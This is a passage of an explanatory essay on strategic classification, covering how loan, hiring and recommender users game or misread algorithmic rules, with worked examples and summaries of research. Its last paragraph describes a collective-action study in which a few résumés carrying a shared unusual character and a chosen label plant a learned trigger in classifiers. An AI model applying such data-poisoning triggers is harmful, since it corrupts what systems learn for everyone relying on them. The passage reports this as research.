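ε measures how far the data move when θ changes by one unit, m measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and L measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change. With squared error, as in the navigation example, m and L are equal, so the condition holds when a one-minute change in the prediction changes the actual time by less than a minute.

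A stable model can be far from optimal. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 50 and later learns who was creditworthy. Applicants with true scores from 40 to 50 have bunched at the cutoff, and almost none of them were creditworthy, so the lender raises it to 51. The new bunch has true scores from 41 to 51, and nine tenths of it is still uncreditworthy, so the lender raises the cutoff again. At 55, half of the bunch is creditworthy, so the lender sees no gain from another increase and retraining stops. There, 5% of decisions are wrong, although a cutoff of 60 would get every decision right. The seller in the earlier pricing example likewise got stuck at $3, a stable price that was not optimal.

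Even this depends on everyone being strategic. If a tenth of applicants never alter their scores, a lender with a cutoff of 55 sees honest people with scores from 50 to 55 who would have repaid. Returning to 50 reduces its errors on the latest data, and then the cutoff starts rising again. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that stable classifiers of this kind no longer exist if any share of people isn't perfectly strategic. It also notes that perfectly informed maximisers would bunch sharply at every cutoff, which real data often don't show. The paper proposes adding noise to the model of how people respond, which smooths out the bunching and makes stable classifiers possible again. Quantal response has a similar effect in the security games, where it removes the attacker's sudden jump between targets.

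### Applicants who misread the rule

People can also see the rule and misunderstand it. In 2024, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh modelled applicants who know which features a classifier uses but misjudge how much each one matters. If the most important feature has a true weight of θ₁, they perceive it as

$$w_1 = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln \theta_1)^{\gamma}\big)$$

This is the Prelec function, an alternative to prospect theory's probability weighting curve that has much the same shape. With γ = 0.5, someone perceives weights of 0.65 and 0.35 as 0.52 and 0.48.

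Suppose a lender gives repayment history a weight of 0.65 and savings a weight of 0.35, and accepts applicants whose weighted total is at least 60. Ana scores 40 for history and 60 for savings, and Beth scores 60 for history and 40 for savings. The effort of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new pairs of scores. Each woman makes the smallest change that she thinks will get her accepted.

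| | Starting score | Score she thinks she has | Effort needed | Effort made | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 47 | 49.6 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 57.5 |
| Beth | 53 | 50.4 | 9.5 | 13.6 | 62.7 |

Ana overrates her savings, stops too early and gets rejected. Beth underrates her repayment history and does more than she needs to. If Beth could put in at most 12 units of effort, she would give up, even though 9.5 would have been enough.

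Ebrahimi and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans online to test how people respond to the weights an AI system gives the parts of a college application. Each participant saw an accurate bar chart of the weights, then advised a family member on how to spend 10 hours preparing the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5 points, and each hour after that added 1 point. The survey varied the number of parts and whether their weights were similar.

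| Parts and weights | Participants | Gave an optimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, balanced | 27 | 21 |
| Four, balanced | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unbalanced | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unbalanced | 24 | 1 |

With two unbalanced parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. Participants spent 2.1 hours too few on the résumé on average. With four unbalanced parts, they spent 4.1 hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which the best plan left out.

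The counts make people look worse than their scores would. The two unbalanced weights were about 0.78 and 0.22, so the best plan adds 25.6 points to the weighted score. A plan with the average error of two hours adds 23.7 points, less than a tenth below the best, and even an equal split adds 22.5.

The survey also can't show that people misread the weights. Respondents had to combine the weights with falling returns to each hour, so some may have understood the chart but got the arithmetic wrong. Others may like to spread their effort. Misreading the weights doesn't explain why, when the weights were balanced, those who erred put too many hours into the résumé, which started with the lower score.

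### Why a firm can lose from applicants' mistakes

A firm often benefits when applicants are bad at gaming its classifier, but this depends on which applicants make mistakes. Suppose 30 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants are just below the cutoff, and the firm gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified one. If all 40 respond rationally and get in, the firm gains 20. If biases keep out most of the unqualified applicants, so that 28 qualified and 2 unqualified applicants get in, it gains 26. But if biases keep out most of the qualified applicants, so that 12 qualified and 8 unqualified applicants get in, it gains only 4.

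A firm that knows about the bias can adjust its classifier, but that may not recover the whole loss. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' simulations, the firm did worse with biased applicants than with rational ones even after choosing the best classifier for each group. Rational responses can help a firm, as in the loan example, where a cutoff of 60 works because qualified applicants reach it and unqualified ones don't. Biased responses blur that separation. In the Ebrahimi simulation, qualified applicants were better off overall when they were biased, because the adjusted classifier accepted some of them who had made no effort.

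### Over-defence and under-defence

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) add the main parts of prospect theory to strategic classification and identify two ways a classifier designed for rational applicants can fail. Over-defence means guarding against changes that people don't make. If the lender sets its cutoff at 60 and nobody raises their score, it wrongly rejects everyone from 50 to 60, a tenth of all applicants. Under-defence occurs when people change more than the designer expected. If applicants are so afraid of rejection that they are willing to raise their scores by 15 points, those with true scores from 45 to 50 also get loans.

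In their model, an applicant has a reference point r between 0 and 1, which is a rough estimate of her own chance of acceptance. In the notation used earlier for prospect theory, her utility from a change is

$$U = w(p')\,(1-r)^{a} \;-\; \lambda\, w(1-p')\,r^{b} \;-\; \lambda\,k\,c^{\,b}$$

where p′ is her chance of acceptance afterwards, c is the effort, k is a weight on effort, λ is loss aversion and w is the probability weighting function. Acceptance is a gain of 1 − r and rejection is a loss of r. Effort counts as a loss too, so λ multiplies it.

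Suppose a change would raise an applicant's chance of acceptance from 20% to 90% and require effort valued at 0.4, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. A rational applicant makes the change because the gain in expected value, 0.7, exceeds 0.4. With r = 0.2 and Lv and colleagues' default parameters, a biased applicant values the better odds at 0.81 but the effort at 2.25 × 0.4, or 0.90, so she doesn't make the change. This result depends on treating effort as a loss, which multiplies it by λ = 2.25. Lv and colleagues also allow λ to be left out of the effort term, in which case she would make the change.

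They also prove that when some applicants don't make the changes the designer expected, the error rate rises by at least

$$P(A)\,(\tau_A - 2\varepsilon_R)$$

where P(A) is the share of such applicants, τ_A is the share of them who get a different decision because they stayed put, and ε_R is the classifier's error rate for them if they had responded rationally. In the loan example these are 0.1, 1 and 0, which gives the ten-point rise exactly.

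Lv and colleagues' method, Pro-SF, trains a classifier on the features that biased applicants would end up with. They used six datasets, including census incomes, credit defaults, diabetes and spam, to compare it with a classifier trained for rational applicants. None of these datasets records how people respond to a classifier, so they simulated the responses. They also ran tests on two datasets of real people's responses, which they credit to Ebrahimi and colleagues.

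| Who responds | Accuracy when trained for rational users | Accuracy of Pro-SF |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all rational | 70–84% | 71–83% |
| Simulated, all biased | 65–78% | 75–89% |
| Simulated, 20% rational | 67–78% | 72–87% |
| Real people, hiring | 68.4% | 79.8% |
| Real people, medical treatment | 71.9% | 78.3% |

The gain of 9 to 13 points with biased users is large but unsurprising, because the simulated users had the kinds of biases that Pro-SF assumes, with only slightly different parameters. The test therefore shows that a correct user model helps, but not that Pro-SF's model is correct. Removing any one of the three biases from the model lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, so it is hard to tell from accuracy alone which biases people have.

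The tests on real people matter more, and Pro-SF also predicted their changes more closely. But Lv and colleagues don't say how many people these data cover or how they decided which applicants were truly qualified. The 2024 version of Ebrahimi and colleagues' study has the college task but no medical one. Lv and colleagues also fitted the parameters to these data and got a loss aversion of about 2.2 in both cases, close to the 1992 estimate from money gambles. Such close agreement is surprising, given how widely the estimates from the Boston ride survey varied.

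Language models can also simulate applicants, and this is realistic if people ask chatbots for advice. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, asked chatbots how people with various profiles should respond to decisions such as hiring and loans. The advice mostly changed applicants' scores in the direction the rational model predicts. It usually fell short of the largest possible improvement and spread effort more evenly across features, rather like the participants in the college task.

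### Rules that people have to guess

Lenders and platforms rarely publish their rules, partly to prevent gaming, but secrecy can backfire. Suppose a lender's cutoff is 60, but applicants infer from their friends' experiences that it is 57. Those with true scores from 50 to 57 raise them to 57 and get rejected. Those from 57 to 60 do nothing, because they think they already qualify, and get rejected too. Only 3% of unaltered scores fall between the two cutoffs, but the misunderstanding makes 10% of decisions wrong.

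*Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls this extra error the price of opacity. It is the classifier's error when people have to learn the rule minus its error when they know it. The paper shows that when people respond strategically, a small mistake about the rule can lead to a large extra error. Its analysis covers classifiers that already allow for strategic behaviour, so a lender whose cutoff of 50 doesn't allow for it could still benefit from keeping the cutoff secret.

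A designer can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, assumes that people share a belief about which classifiers are likely, and that the designer may tell them something true but incomplete. Suppose applicants think a lender's cutoff is equally likely to be 60 or 70. Someone with a true score of 52 would have to pay $800 to reach 60, for a half chance of a $1,000 loan. She doesn't try, and the lender loses a good borrower. If the lender truthfully rules out 70, she raises her score and gets the loan.

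People's beliefs about an algorithm may have little to do with its actual rule. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) reports twelve experiments, with more than 13,000 people, on self-presentation to AI assessors. People who expected an AI assessor emphasised their analytical side and played down their emotions. In a separate survey of over 1,400 applicants who had taken a game-based assessment, those who most strongly suspected that an algorithm was involved also reported adjusting their behaviour most. The survey result could reflect other differences between suspicious and unsuspicious applicants, so the experiments are better evidence that the belief itself changes behaviour. If an employer trains a classifier on these applicants, the training data will partly reflect their guesses about it.

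### Users who train their own feeds

On a feed, a user's clicks affect what she sees next. A user who takes this into account values an action a at

$$V(a) = u(a) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[F \mid a\big]$$

where u(a) is the immediate value, F is how much she will enjoy her later feed, and δ is how much she cares about it now. The expectation comes from her own beliefs about how the system works.

Suppose a celebrity video is worth 0.5 to a user, but she thinks that watching it will bring in more gossip and lower the value of her later feed by 1. With δ = 1, the total value of watching is −0.5. Under the logit rule with β = 1 and skipping worth 0, she watches 38% of the time, compared with 62% if she ignored the future. A system built on the assumption that her clicks reflect only her taste would estimate the video's value to her as −0.5, even though she enjoys it.

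In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry modelled a platform and a user playing such a game repeatedly. They found that strategic behaviour can help the platform in the short term, since users steer it towards feeds they like. But the same behaviour makes the data unreliable for any other purpose. If the platform used our viewer's clicks to plan a page of popular videos that didn't affect her feed, it would expect her to watch 38% of the gossip when she would really watch 62%. The researchers connect this to trust, because a user who trusts the platform to react sensibly to a click has less reason to hide her tastes.

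*Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), by Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata, models a recommender that commits to a policy, observes what a new user consumes, and then bases its recommendations on that. Users in the model exaggerate what distinguishes them from people with other tastes. A jazz fan who also enjoys chart hits may avoid the hits at the start, in case the recommender classifies her as a typical pop listener and stops offering jazz. People with minority tastes therefore miss out on popular content they would like. One proposed remedy is to tell users that widely liked items won't affect their recommendations. In a large online survey for the paper, users reported choosing content to influence later recommendations.

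*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) provides experimental evidence of strategic behaviour, using a purpose-built music player. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The experiment also varied how much participants' actions affected later outcomes, and the researchers concluded from these comparisons that a desire to please the experimenters wasn't the main explanation.

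In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants clearly reported such behaviour on the platforms they use, 28% said they didn't do it, and 25% gave ambiguous answers. Some wanted to help the algorithm, while others wanted to hide information from it, for example by ignoring songs they liked to avoid hearing too many similar ones. The survey doesn't show how often they did this. If it affects only one click in a hundred, it may have little effect on most predictions.

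Some people alter their behaviour to train a system even when they won't benefit. In 2024, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool reported experiments in which people accepted or rejected proposed splits of money. Those who knew their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this lost them money, and many continued to do so when their choices no longer trained anything. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool point out that asking for consent to AI training may also change the data, since people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

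### When users and systems both learn

Strategic classification usually assumes that people respond immediately and correctly to each new rule. In practice they learn over weeks or months, while the system also retrains. Tijana Zrnic and colleagues argued in 2021 that the side that adapts more slowly then leads, and the other side responds to it. If a lender changes its cutoff once a year and applicants adjust within weeks, the lender leads, as in the standard game. If the lender retrains its model every night and applicants' habits change over months, the applicants in effect commit to a way of behaving and the lender responds.

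This reversal can be good for both sides. Suppose all applicants add 5 points to their scores. If the lender retrains quickly, it moves its cutoff to 55 and makes the right decisions, and the applicants have each spent $500 for nothing. If they learn as a group, as Zrnic and colleagues assume by treating them as a single learner, they will stop adding points. A lone applicant still gains from adding points, however, because her record is too small a part of the data to move the cutoff.

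Nika Haghtalab, Chara Podimata and Kunhe Yang studied people who never see the system's rule and have to forecast it, assuming only that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events people give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Under this assumption, a system that learns over many rounds can eventually do about as well as if people had known its rule from the start. Calibration is a reasonable assumption for people who get frequent feedback, but a doubtful one for someone who applies for a mortgage twice in her life.

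In hiring, results can change as each side learns what the other knows. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research on 70,000 job applicants, which considers what happens when applicants can choose between an AI and a human interviewer. Their choice contains information about their ability. If firms ignore it, applicants pick whichever interviewer suits them, and firms make more hires, including more bad ones. If firms use it without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, which helps high-ability applicants and hurts low-ability ones. This inequality remains when both sides know the choice is a signal. A firm that measured the signal's value while applicants were unaware of it could therefore be wrong about its value a year later.

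### Beliefs, foresight and coordination

Quantal response and prospect theory describe how a person chooses among options with known consequences. Neither explains how she forms beliefs about those consequences. Prospect theory models how an applicant misweights a 20% chance of acceptance, but the modeller has to supply the 20%, even if the applicant believes her chance is 60%. A quantal response equilibrium includes beliefs about other players and requires those beliefs to be correct on average. But the applicants who think the cutoff is 57 and the job seekers who hide their emotions from an AI may hold systematically wrong beliefs.

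Foresight is easier to add to the model than to estimate from data. The Boltzmann-rational version of the logit rule already uses long-run values, so V(a) can replace immediate utility. But a viewer who avoids gossip because she dislikes it can produce the same clicks as one who enjoys it but doesn't want it to fill her feed. A platform could distinguish them by offering a private mode in which clicks don't affect recommendations, then comparing choices with and without it. This works only if users believe the mode is private.

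Both theories also describe one person at a time, and applications usually treat users' choices as independent. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a 5% chance of logging off in a given minute. If they decide independently, about 50 will log off, and rarely fewer than 30 or more than 70. A ride-hailing platform using such a model would treat 200 simultaneous departures as practically impossible, or as a sign that something had happened in the city. But Ebrahimi and colleagues mention Uber drivers who coordinate to trigger surge pricing, the higher fares charged when few cars are available. A model of a single driver cannot predict this with any value of β or λ, because each driver gains from logging off only if many others do too.

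Coordinated users can also influence what a system learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues trained classifiers to identify skills from tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés. A small fraction of the résumés contained the same unusual character, paired with a label the group had chosen. The classifiers learned the association and gave that label to other résumés with the character. A freelancer acting alone would have had almost no effect.
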